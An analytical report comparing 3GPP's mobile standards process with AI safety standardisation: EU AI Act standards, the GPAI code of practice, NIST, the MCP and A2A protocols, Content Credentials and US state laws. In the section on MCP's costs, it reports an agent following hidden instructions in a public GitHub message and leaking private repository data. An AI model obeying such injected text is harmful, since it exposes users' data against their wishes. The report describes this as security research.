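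The postponement was reasonable, since companies would otherwise have had to guess what the law required of them. But it meant that JTC 21's delay pushed back the law, whereas the ITU's calendar for 6G helps 3GPP finish on time by putting pressure on its delegates.

In Farrell and Simcoe's model, both sides lose something with every month of delay. But a company that expects a safety standard to be expensive may save money with each month of delay, especially if the law does not apply until the standard is finished. There is no evidence that anyone on JTC 21 stalled for this reason, but the rules gave such a company little incentive to hurry.

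The Commission can apply pressure because the Act allows it to write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it had no current plans to do so, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were not good enough.

### A code written in nine months

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including the risk of a model helping someone build or use weapons of mass destruction. These rules took effect in August 2025, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It pointed developers to a code of practice instead.

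Drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice began on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office chaired the four working groups and wrote the text. They published three drafts, took comments on each and decided for themselves what to change. They finished on 10 July 2025, a little over nine months after drafting began and about ten weeks after their deadline. The Commission endorsed the code three weeks later.

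The chairs didn't need anyone's agreement, so people who objected to the code could only try to persuade them. The chairs were therefore the neutral party that, in Farrell and Simcoe's model, can end a contest between companies early.

This speed had two drawbacks. First, only a harmonised standard gives a company the presumption that it complies with the law. A developer that signs the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the authorities are freer to disagree. Second, a company that never agreed to the text can refuse to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still binds companies that did not sign, and they must show compliance another way.

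The code is also imprecise in places. One of its commitments requires a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), which came out more than 15 months after the code was finished, is entirely about how developers should interpret this commitment. The report applies the methods lawyers use to interpret statutes, compares the commitment with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist.

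3GPP's specifications also need years of clarification, so the code's need for it is not a serious criticism by itself. But 3GPP corrects the specification itself, whereas the report leaves the code's wording unchanged and gives developers a second document to read.

Comparing nine months with 41 does not isolate the effect of procedure, because the two tasks differed in scope. The code mostly concerns how a few dozen companies at most should organise their work, while JTC 21's standards have to suit thousands of companies and systems as different as exam-marking software and border controls. Still, the committee's EN 18286 also concerns how companies organise themselves, and drafting it alone took three times as long as the entire code.

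### NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

In the United States, NIST writes voluntary guidance on AI and publishes it under its own name. It consults widely but, like the chairs of the European code, does not need consensus. Its AI Risk Management Framework came out in January 2023, 18 months after NIST first asked the public for ideas. In October 2023 a presidential order gave NIST 270 days to produce a companion document on generative AI, and NIST published one on the 270th day.

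NIST has also tried to speed up the formal standards bodies. It develops preliminary texts, called "zero drafts", with a broad range of people and offers them to standards committees as a starting point. This could spare a committee some of the slow early work, though the committee would still have to agree on the result. In June 2025 the government renamed NIST's centre for testing advanced models from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

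The leading developers have their own body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes reports on safety practices, such as how to evaluate a model for dangerous capabilities. Its members know these models better than anyone on a formal committee, but they are also describing what counts as good practice for their own companies, and nobody outside those companies has a vote.

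Roberts and Ziosi observe that documents from such groups often work much like standards. But the number of these documents is becoming a problem. The interviewees said they felt overwhelmed by overlapping guidance, and a company can pick the document with the least demanding requirements.

### Who sits on the committees

3GPP publishes its attendance lists, so anyone can estimate how many hours its delegates spend in meetings. Outsiders cannot make that estimate for JTC 21. The committee's online platform lists the national standards body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct bars participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from a meeting.

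Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied with the results of a questionnaire that one of the committee's own task groups had sent out in March 2025. By this count, more than half of the experts were independent or came from civil society, public authorities or universities.

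Both descriptions could be true, because some members can give far more time than others. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that Big Tech pays some experts to work on standards 80 hours a week, while those from civil society struggle to find five. Suppose 45 of 100 experts work for companies at 40 hours a week and the other 55 manage five hours each. The companies would have a minority of the seats but 87% of the working time. The questionnaire's "independents" may also include consultants with corporate clients. The complainants wanted such consultants to be required to declare their interests.

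The EU gives a total of about 4.2 million euros a year to four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, for all their work on standards, including those for AI. The organisation for small firms leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them.

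Newer AI laboratories have been much less involved in standards work than older technology companies. According to Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees, OpenAI was largely absent from the formal committees. It had no tradition of such work and little reason to start. Some older companies place experts on several national committees, which gives them influence over more than one country's vote.

Newcomers also take a long time to learn the process. One interviewee thought it took over 18 months to become comfortable in it, which is as long as ISO's shortest schedule for writing a standard. Attempts to include more people have slowed some of the work, because some new participants could not attend regularly and reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

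In November 2026 the Ombudsman took up part of the complaint and asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had resisted some of the proposed changes, arguing that strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies' engineers, whose knowledge the committee needs, and that releasing drafts would commercially harm CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards rather than giving them away as 3GPP does.

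### The case for leaving the frontier to others

Roberts and Ziosi chose 50 interviewees with different interests: people who write formal standards, people who work for competing institutions, and people in government and business who have to use the standards. They asked all of them how well existing standards suit advanced AI and who should fill the gaps.

Their test case, fairness, shows how hard it is to standardise values. American regulators use a four-fifths rule of thumb for discrimination in hiring. If an employer accepts 50% of male applicants, the rule treats a rate below 40% for women as a possible sign of discrimination. An interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Fairness is even harder to standardise for language models, because they produce text and there may be no accepted and rejected applicants to count.

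Roberts and Ziosi therefore distinguish standards, which set out rules and processes, from specifications, which give detailed technical requirements. A standard might require a developer to test for bias and act on the results, while a specification would define which test to use and how to score it. They would leave specifications to industry groups and government AI institutes, which can revise them more quickly.

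Roberts and Ziosi considered two other answers. One was to let newer groups replace the formal bodies altogether, as the IETF did for the internet. They rejected it because companies have less reason to write strict rules about harm than they had to connect their networks. The other was for ISO to make more use of its fast procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a finished specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi thought these procedures would still be too slow, and that lighter scrutiny would make it easier for companies to capture the process.

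The proposal is sensible, but the evidence has limits. Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that one case cannot represent all of AI governance, and fairness is unusually contested. A committee might agree more easily on how to protect a model from theft. Interviews also show what experts believe causes delay, but they don't measure those causes. And someone has to make sure the detailed specifications are strict enough, which is difficult if the companies that will follow them are their main authors.

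*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards on risk management, including one for medical devices. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

The companies' frameworks name particular dangers and set thresholds that trigger action. Some also provide for incident reports and model testing by outside experts, which the general risk standards rarely or never mention. But the frameworks often leave out how the company defines risk, why it chose a threshold and how it would know that a safeguard is sufficient. The standards call for all of this, in a vocabulary that other industries have used for decades, but give almost no guidance specific to frontier AI. Ziosi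 and colleagues recommend combining the two in future standards. That would give the formal committees a task they are good at, since much of the text would come from practices that companies already follow.

### Two clocks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are slower. The UK's AI Security Institute, using a stricter version of the measure, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in May 2026, and Anthropic put it at roughly four months in June.

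If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(19.5/4), or about 29, over 3GPP's mean interval of 19.5 months. The factor is about 100 if the doubling time is 89 days, and about 7 if it is seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025.

Another measure of pace is how long the best model stays the best. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, and its data from 2026 give the leading model a median tenure of seven weeks. At that rate the lead changes hands about 12 times between two 3GPP releases. (This treats every lead as lasting as long as the median one. A single long lead would reduce the count.)

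The same sums for other documents give the following:

| Document or schedule | Months | Growth in time horizon | Changes of leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's guidance on generative AI | 9 | 5-fold | 6 |
| EU code of practice | 9 | 5-fold | 6 |
| ISO's shortest schedule | 18 | 23-fold | 11 |
| 3GPP's mean interval | 19.5 | 29-fold | 12 |
| ISO's longest schedule | 36 | 512-fold | 22 |
| EN 18286, from request to citation | 41 | about 1,200-fold | 25 |

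These figures apply today's pace to every row, not the actual pace during each project. We can give a rough historical figure for EN 18286. When the Commission sent its request in May 2023, the leading model was GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In March 2026, before the standard was ready, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, which is at least 270 times as long.

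A longer time horizon does not make a standard obsolete by the same factor, so 3GPP's pace may be less hopeless for AI than this comparison suggests. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can work 29 times as long is not 29 times as dangerous. More importantly, a standard has to change only when one of its assumptions stops being true.

EN 18286 took 41 months but may still be useful, because it is much closer to a rule about how developers test models than to one that sets a score on a particular test. A rule of the first kind might require a developer to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before release, have an outsider check the results and name the person who decides. It could remain useful through a dozen changes of leading model. A rule requiring models to score below 60% on a particular set of 200 questions would fail as soon as the questions leaked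 into the training data or ordinary, harmless models reached 60%.

Even general standards become outdated when a new kind of system arrives. SC 42 published its basic vocabulary for AI in 2022, and by late 2025 it was planning an amendment to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A body that revised its texts every 20 months would handle such changes well enough, but it could not keep the detailed tests up to date.

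### Tests that are not ready to standardise

METR's measurements show how quickly a test can become outdated. METR introduced the current version of its test in January 2026, and by May it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few tasks that long. A formal standard that prescribed those tasks would have been out of date before a committee could approve it.

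It is also unclear what a test result means for safety. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies set their thresholds mostly by capability, without a transparent link to the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose a trial finds that a model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure by 10 percentage points. If 100 people a year tried to misuse the model and 1% of them could overcome every other obstacle, the model would add one successful attack a decade. If 1,000 people tried, it would add one a year. The trial result would be the same in both cases, so someone has to estimate how many people would try and what share could overcome the other obstacles, and there is very little evidence to base those estimates on.

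This helps to explain why JTC 21 has found its job so hard. When the Commission reviews a harmonised standard, its checklist includes reproducible tests, requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and rules about the product instead of the company's competence. 3GPP can meet criteria like these for a phone's transmission power, but researchers have not yet worked out tests that would meet them for many properties of an AI system. Without such tests, a committee can write about procedures, as JTC 21 did first, or wait for the science. A stricter schedule or an easier vote would not produce the tests that are missing.

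## Where AI companies have agreed quickly

AI companies can agree quickly when they want their software to work together. In November 2024 Anthropic published a protocol for connecting AI models to other programs, and within six months OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had announced support for it. These companies are among those whose safety standards are late or missing, so neither a lack of engineers nor rivalry alone can explain the delay.

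### The Model Context Protocol

An AI agent that arranges a meeting has to read a calendar and add an entry to it. As Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains, developers used to write a separate connection for every new source of data. Ten AI applications that each work with the same 100 tools could need 1,000 connections. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs to support it only once, for a total of 110 implementations.

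Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's owner runs a program called a server, and the AI application contains a client. The client asks the server which tools it offers and passes the descriptions to the model. When the model calls a calendar search tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the search terms, and the server returns the result.

Two Anthropic engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, created the protocol. Anthropic released it with software kits and ready-made servers for services such as Google Drive and Slack, so developers could try it immediately.

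OpenAI adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol four months after its release (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol*, 2025). Google followed within about two weeks (Tech Newsday, *Google Adopts Anthropic’s Model Context Protocol*, 2025). In May 2025, Microsoft announced support in Windows 11, GitHub and several other products (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI joined the protocol's steering committee that month.

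Putting the protocol to use took longer than announcing it. Google announced support across its own services only in December 2025. By then the Model Context Protocol (2025) project reported 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits and 10,000 active servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put the downloads above 400 million. These figures come from the protocol's promoters, and they don't measure the number of users because automated systems may download the same kit many times. But the support from Anthropic's direct competitors is hard to dismiss as promotion.

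The protocol's versions have appeared at these intervals:

| Publication date | Months since the previous version | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2024 | – | First version |
| 26 March 2025 | 4 | First rules on authorisation |
| 18 June 2025 | 3 | Stricter rules on authorisation |
| 25 November 2025 | 5 | Formal governance; experimental support for long tasks |
| 28 July 2026 | 8 | No more sessions between client and server; formal extensions |
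| 30 March 2027 (planned) | 8 | – |

The first five versions of MCP came out within 20 months, about the time between two 3GPP releases. But each 3GPP release covers hundreds of specifications for a whole mobile network, while MCP covers one kind of connection between programs. So MCP's speed is poor evidence that 3GPP could work faster.

### Why Anthropic's rivals accepted its design

In the simple war of attrition described earlier, companies hold out longer when they have more to gain from winning, and give in sooner when delay costs more. A company that gets its technology into a mobile radio standard may collect royalties for years. Anthropic collects none from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Under the project's governance page, new contributions must use the Apache licence, which lets anyone use the work without paying. OpenAI therefore lost little by accepting a rival's protocol,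 while delay would have left its models with fewer tools.

Anthropic also published a working design before its rivals had agreed on an alternative, so the rivals didn't have to negotiate a text. They could adopt the protocol that developers were already using or ask those developers to support a second one.

Agreement on a protocol for connecting agents to each other followed a similar course. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A) on 9 April 2025 and eleven weeks later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Under A2A, an agent publishes a "card" describing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can read the card and send work to the first agent, even if different companies built them.

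IBM had a competing protocol but merged it into A2A in August 2025. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) dates the first stable version of A2A to March 2026, eleven months after Google announced the protocol. The mobile industry took about 18 years to converge on one standard, but it had to replace radio equipment and settle patent claims, whereas IBM only had to abandon some new software.

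More than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). Support can mean little more than a logo on a website, but some companies have built products on A2A. Huawei uses it to connect its phones' AI assistant to the agents inside apps, and WeChat is adopting it so that an assistant can start a message or call. A2A, which was designed at Google, has spread to Chinese companies without a negotiation like 3GPP's.

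### Who decides

Anthropic published the first version of MCP without a committee's approval, and other companies decided whether to use it. The project introduced formal governance only in July 2025, eight months later, after publishing three versions.

Anyone can now propose a change in writing. Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. The governance page calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life". One Lead Maintainer is Soria Parra, the protocol's co-creator. The other is Den Delimarsky, who works at Anthropic, according to the announcement of his appointment (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

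Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to these rules, and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve it. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) set a minimum comment period of five days and rejected 30 days as excessive. At 3GPP, a chair has to circulate the agenda 21 days before a meeting.

Companies have no votes in MCP, so it has no equivalent of 3GPP's 71% ballot among members. Seats belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employers. An engineer from Amazon Web Services works alongside Anthropic's staff as a Core Maintainer, but maintainers from other companies can't outvote the Lead Maintainers.

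A dissatisfied company can leave, however, because the licence allows it to copy the protocol and develop its own version. It would lose some compatibility, but if several large companies left together, Anthropic would lose some too. The Lead Maintainers therefore have a good reason to listen to dissatisfied companies.

Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. A2A joined the same foundation in August 2026. According to The Stack, eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's strategy, budget and choice of new projects. But Anthropic said MCP's governance would not change. The move therefore does more to prevent one company from owning the protocol than to change who decides what goes into it.

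This arrangement is an alternative to consensus, so it isn't evidence that consensus is quick. Companies converged on one design because each found it worth adopting, and those that disliked parts of it had no formal way to stop it. Their decisions were voluntary, but only organisations able to build or reject the protocol took part, so people whose private files an agent can now reach had no say.

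### What the speed cost

The first version of MCP had no rules for authorisation, which is how a server checks that a client may see a user's data. The project added them four months after publication, when developers were already building on the protocol. They used a common method in which the user signs in and the client receives a token, a string of characters that works as a temporary key. In June 2025 the project began requiring clients to state which server a token was for, so that a malicious server could not use the token to get into another server.

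The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol contained six more proposals on authorisation. One addresses an attack in which a client that uses many servers confuses two sign-in services and sends one service's secret code to the other. Under the new rule, a sign-in service puts its own name in its reply and the client checks it. In a future version, clients will be expected to reject replies without a name, which gives sign-in services time to adapt (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Basin and colleagues proposed a similar repair for 5G's login, so slower drafting might not have prevented the mistake. But 3GPP had at least specified a login procedure before anyone built the phones.

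Researchers soon found weaknesses in products that used MCP. In July 2025 the security company JFrog reported a flaw in mcp-remote, a popular program for connecting to remote servers. A malicious server could run commands on the user's computer by sending the program a false sign-in address. The program's developer could fix the flaw with an update.

Another weakness, prompt injection, is harder to repair. In May 2025 researchers at Invariant Labs demonstrated it on agents connected to GitHub, where programmers store code. They posted a message containing hidden instructions in a public project. When a user asked an agent to look at the project's messages, the agent followed the instructions and copied information from the user's private projects into public view. Every message in such an attack can conform to the protocol, because the fault is in how the model behaves. No change to the message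 format can make a model ignore the wrong instructions, though limiting what an agent can reach reduces the damage.

Developers also had to rewrite working software. Until July 2026, a client opened a session with a server, and a company running many copies of its server had to make sure each request reached a copy that had a record of that session. The new version removed sessions, a change that makes large services easier to run but is incompatible with the old method. The project also redesigned its support for long tasks after eight months, so anyone who had built on the experimental version had to change their code.

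A software company can cope with this more easily than a phone maker that has already sold millions of handsets, but only up to a point. At a meeting in March 2026, large users of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) called indefinite support for old versions "corrosive tech debt", according to the project's proposal for retiring features. The project now announces that it will drop a feature at least twelve months before removing it.

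MCP's maintainers also require a matching test before a change to the protocol can become final, whereas 3GPP allows tests to be added after the freeze. They can do this because most of their tests only need to check how one program responds to another.

### A calendar like 3GPP's

In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol project announced that it would publish a version every six months, in March and September. Planning will start eight months before each release, so work on successive versions will overlap by two months. New features must be ready two and a half months before publication or wait for a later version. In the final month, the maintainers will accept only critical security fixes and repairs to faults that would block the release.

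The maintainers made the change because people writing proposals and software needed to know when the text would stop changing, as companies that build 3GPP equipment do. Eight months is still about a third of the 24 to 30 months that 3GPP takes from approving a release's content to freezing its code.

The promise is new, and the first release under it is not due until 30 March 2027. An earlier version gives some reason for optimism, because in 2025 the project kept its release date despite publishing the draft for testing three days late, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Keeping the date shortened the testing period from 14 days to 11, much as 3GPP gave up the gap between its last two freezes in Release 16.

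### The same companies on safety

Anthropic also published first in safety, releasing a framework in September 2023 that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind released frameworks within eight months, so the idea spread almost as quickly as MCP did. But each company wrote its own text and chose its own thresholds, and the frameworks still differed when Ziosi and colleagues compared them in 2025.

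If OpenAI had changed MCP's messages to suit itself, its models would have stopped working with other companies' servers. It loses no such compatibility when its threshold for a dangerous model differs from Anthropic's. The two payoff tables given earlier differ in this way, which suggests that leading by example can spread a safety practice without producing a common standard. A safety threshold is also harder to write than a message format, so incentives may not fully explain why the companies agreed on MCP but not on a threshold.

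MCP does contain a few labels that could help with safety. A server can mark a tool as "read-only" or "destructive", and a client could use the label to decide when to ask the user for permission. The Model Context Protocol blog describes these labels as hints. Companies can agree on such labels quickly, but a malicious server can still label a tool that deletes files as read-only.

### Content Credentials

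Labels that record where a picture or video came from fall between these two cases. They need a common format, as protocols do, but many of the benefits go to the public. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the main specification. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the image-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, and the coalition published version 1.0 about eleven months later. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024.

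A camera, editing program or AI image generator that follows the specification attaches a record of how the file was made (marketed as "Content Credentials"). It puts a digital fingerprint of the picture in the record and signs the record with a secret key. If someone alters the picture without making a new record, the fingerprint no longer matches. But anyone can remove the record by taking a screenshot, and many websites discard it when they process an upload, so a picture without a record may be real or fake.

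Agreeing on the format and adding it to image generators was the easier part. The label is useful only if the platforms where people see the picture keep it and display it, and they gain little by doing so. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight large social platforms. The file carried Content Credentials, but only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look.

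One video can't establish how often platforms fail to label such material, and they may have improved since. But Google and Meta had both been on C2PA's steering committee for at least a year by then, and Meta's Facebook and Instagram were among the platforms that showed no label. Such a company evidently found it much easier to help write a standard than to act on it.

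## Which parts of the 3GPP process could be used for AI safety

3GPP's methods for writing a standard on time would mostly work for AI safety, but they would not make companies follow the standard. Mobile companies follow 3GPP's standards out of commercial interest. AI companies would need a legal reason to follow a safety standard.

### Writing the text

Formal change requests are the easiest feature to copy. They require a numbered text that everyone can read and a secretary who records each change, and neither is harder to provide for AI. CEN and CENELEC sell their standards, which hinders open correction, but a publicly funded body could publish for free as 3GPP does. In Europe, the presumption of conformity attaches to the version the Commission has cited, so corrections would need a fast route to citation, or companies would gain no legal benefit from following them.

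Fixed release dates with variable content require a standard whose parts can be published separately, and this is only partly true of an AI safety standard. A committee can publish a reporting format before it has finished a test of hacking ability, but it can't leave out biological weapons without acknowledging the omission. An interim rule could cover such a gap by requiring developers to publish the method they used wherever the committee had no agreed test. Developers would then have a reason to help finish the common test, since each would otherwise have to defend its own method.

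Parallel releases depend on having enough people, but few know how to test the most advanced models, and developers and governments already compete for those who do. A short overlap between editions is realistic, with one team trying out a finished draft while another chooses subjects for the next edition. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers plan a two-month overlap.

A 71% vote is fair only if the voters represent the people affected. If any company could register, developers and their suppliers might reach 71% by themselves. Fixed seats would prevent this. For example, if developers, governments, and universities and civil society each had 16 of 48 seats, a proposal would need 35 votes. Any two groups together would have only 32, so every proposal would need at least three votes from the third. However, any group voting as a block could stop a proposal. A neutral chair could break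 a deadlock by choosing between the options, with the choice expiring at the next edition.

Regional bodies can adopt a common text only if their governments want roughly the same thing. American states have come close to a common text without a standards body. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on advanced AI, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. Trade rules help a little. As Roberts and Ziosi explain, the World Trade Organization encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards, but with broad exceptions. A difference in definitions can easily block a common text, as the Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows. A common text could specify test methods and report formats and leave limits on risk as national options.

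### Money, deadlines and tests

Paid delegates need employers who expect to profit from the work. Large AI developers could easily afford them, but universities and civil society groups could not. A levy on developers could pay for independent experts. Illinois's plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering its law is a partial precedent. Roberts and Ziosi also suggest small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries. They suggest that academics get credit for standards work, as they do for citations.

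Essential patents are the one feature of the 3GPP process that AI safety standards should not copy, because royalties would discourage companies from running the best tests. Governments or foundations could instead pay researchers to develop tests and publish the methods under an open licence.

An outside deadline works if missing it hurts the people who control the pace. Missing the EU's deadline did not have this effect, because lawmakers postponed companies' duties when the standards were late. A stricter default could restore the pressure. For example, if the committee had not agreed on a test by the deadline, developers would have to let a government institute test each new model before release, which would delay their releases. But members who preferred the default might stall to get it, so the default has to be something that every group would rather avoid.

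Conformance tests would suit report formats, logs and the controls for stopping a model, but generally not a model's dangerous abilities. For those, auditors could check that the developer followed an agreed test procedure, with questions that a public institute renews. Such an audit can establish that the developer ran the tests, but not that the model is safe.

| 3GPP feature | Use it for AI safety? | Condition or substitute |
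|---|---|---|
| Formal change requests | Yes | Free publication and quick legal citation |
| Fixed dates, variable content | Yes, with limits | An interim duty wherever a test is missing |
| Parallel releases | A short overlap | More trained evaluators |
| Supermajority vote | Yes, altered | Fixed seats for each group |
| Regional adoption of one text | For methods and formats | National options for risk limits |
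| Paid full-time delegates | Yes | A levy or public grants |
| Essential patents | No | Paid research under an open licence |
| Outside deadlines | Yes | A default that every group wants to avoid |
| Conformance tests | In part | Audits and renewable test questions |

### Making it pay to use the same standard

A law can give companies a reason to adopt the same standard without requiring them to use it. Suppose proving compliance with a legal requirement costs a developer 6 if it uses its own method and 4 if it follows a recognised standard. The developer saves 2 by choosing the standard. If auditors get better at checking the standard as more developers use it, the saving grows, which gives AI safety a weak version of the mobile industry's network effect. Developers have this incentive only if the government enforces the requirement.

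The EU's presumption of conformity is Europe's strongest incentive to converge on a standard. Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, it can cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. But the Commission has chosen to try out its code of practice before starting work on standards for general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*. The most advanced models therefore have no standard to which the presumption could apply.

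Illinois will require annual audits of some AI developers from 1 January 2028 under Senate Bill 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The details below come from the state Senate's version of the text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and some may differ in the signed law. The audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. An independent auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework. The auditor must not have a financial interest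 in the developer, and its fee must not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

The framework has to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the law does not name a standard that every developer must meet. Each developer could therefore write a different framework, and the one with the vaguest promises would find them easiest to keep. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $3 million about every two days, so a fine would hardly deter it from trying to get two months ahead of a rival, though a bad audit report may be a stronger deterrent.

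Two other clauses in the Illinois text could encourage convergence. The first requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, but the text does not specify the format, so a standards body could define one. The second requires Illinois to list any federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent rules on risk, incident reports and audits. A developer may choose to follow the listed federal rules instead of the state's, and breaking them then counts as breaking state law. A federal standard could therefore become binding in Illinois for developers that choose it.

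### California's weaker incentive

The March 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have given developers legal immunity if an approved private body had certified their AI (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). By May, the bill offered only a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). A later version would have created a state commission to write both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

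The law the governor signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in its final form in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has neither the presumption nor the commission. By 2028, a state agency must set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider existing standards and convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts in AI safety. But no developer has to hire one of these organisations. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

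The change made certification much less valuable. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, for an expected loss of $10 million. A presumption that halved its chance of losing would be worth $5 million a year, but nobody can say in advance what "relevant" evidence is worth. The legislature had good reason to be careful, though. A strong presumption would make it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation, so it is safe only if the standard behind it is demanding.

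Assembly Bill 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out the audits the law covers without registering, and registered auditors must follow independence rules. California has not yet decided what most of these auditors should check, and MLex (2026) describes the two laws as a first step towards future audit requirements.

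### Buyers and insurers

Mobile operators can expect certified phones because they buy so many. Roberts and Ziosi describe how large buyers in other industries have changed their suppliers' behaviour by demanding certificates, but they doubt this will work as well for general-purpose AI, whose customers are spread across the economy. Governments are an exception. A ministry could refuse to buy any model without an evaluation report in an agreed format, and if several governments required the same format, developers would have a commercial reason to prefer that format. The rule would affect only companies that want government contracts, and a new government could drop it. The report would also have to identify the model version it covered, because developers update their models often.

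Insurers could charge safer developers lower premiums if they knew how much a safety measure reduced claims. They can learn this from past claims for frequent losses, such as leaks of customer data. They have no comparable record for catastrophes, and a developer facing damages far larger than its assets has little reason to insure against the full amount. Insurance is therefore more likely to spread standards for ordinary faults than for the worst dangers.

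### Voluntary federal promises

The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for developers to give the government early access to advanced models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes the order as a continuation of the model-testing commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023, with more emphasis on cybersecurity and national security. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

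The framework was still secret three months later, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. 3GPP's drafts are public, so outside experts can look for mistakes in them. Secrecy may protect some details of security tests, but it prevents this kind of review.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it has no legal force. The Illinois law also calls for an outside auditor, and Illinois can fine a company that doesn't hire one. The accord could still make auditing normal among rivals, but it does little to deter a developer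 that expects to gain more by breaking its promise than it would lose in reputation.

### A role for government institutes

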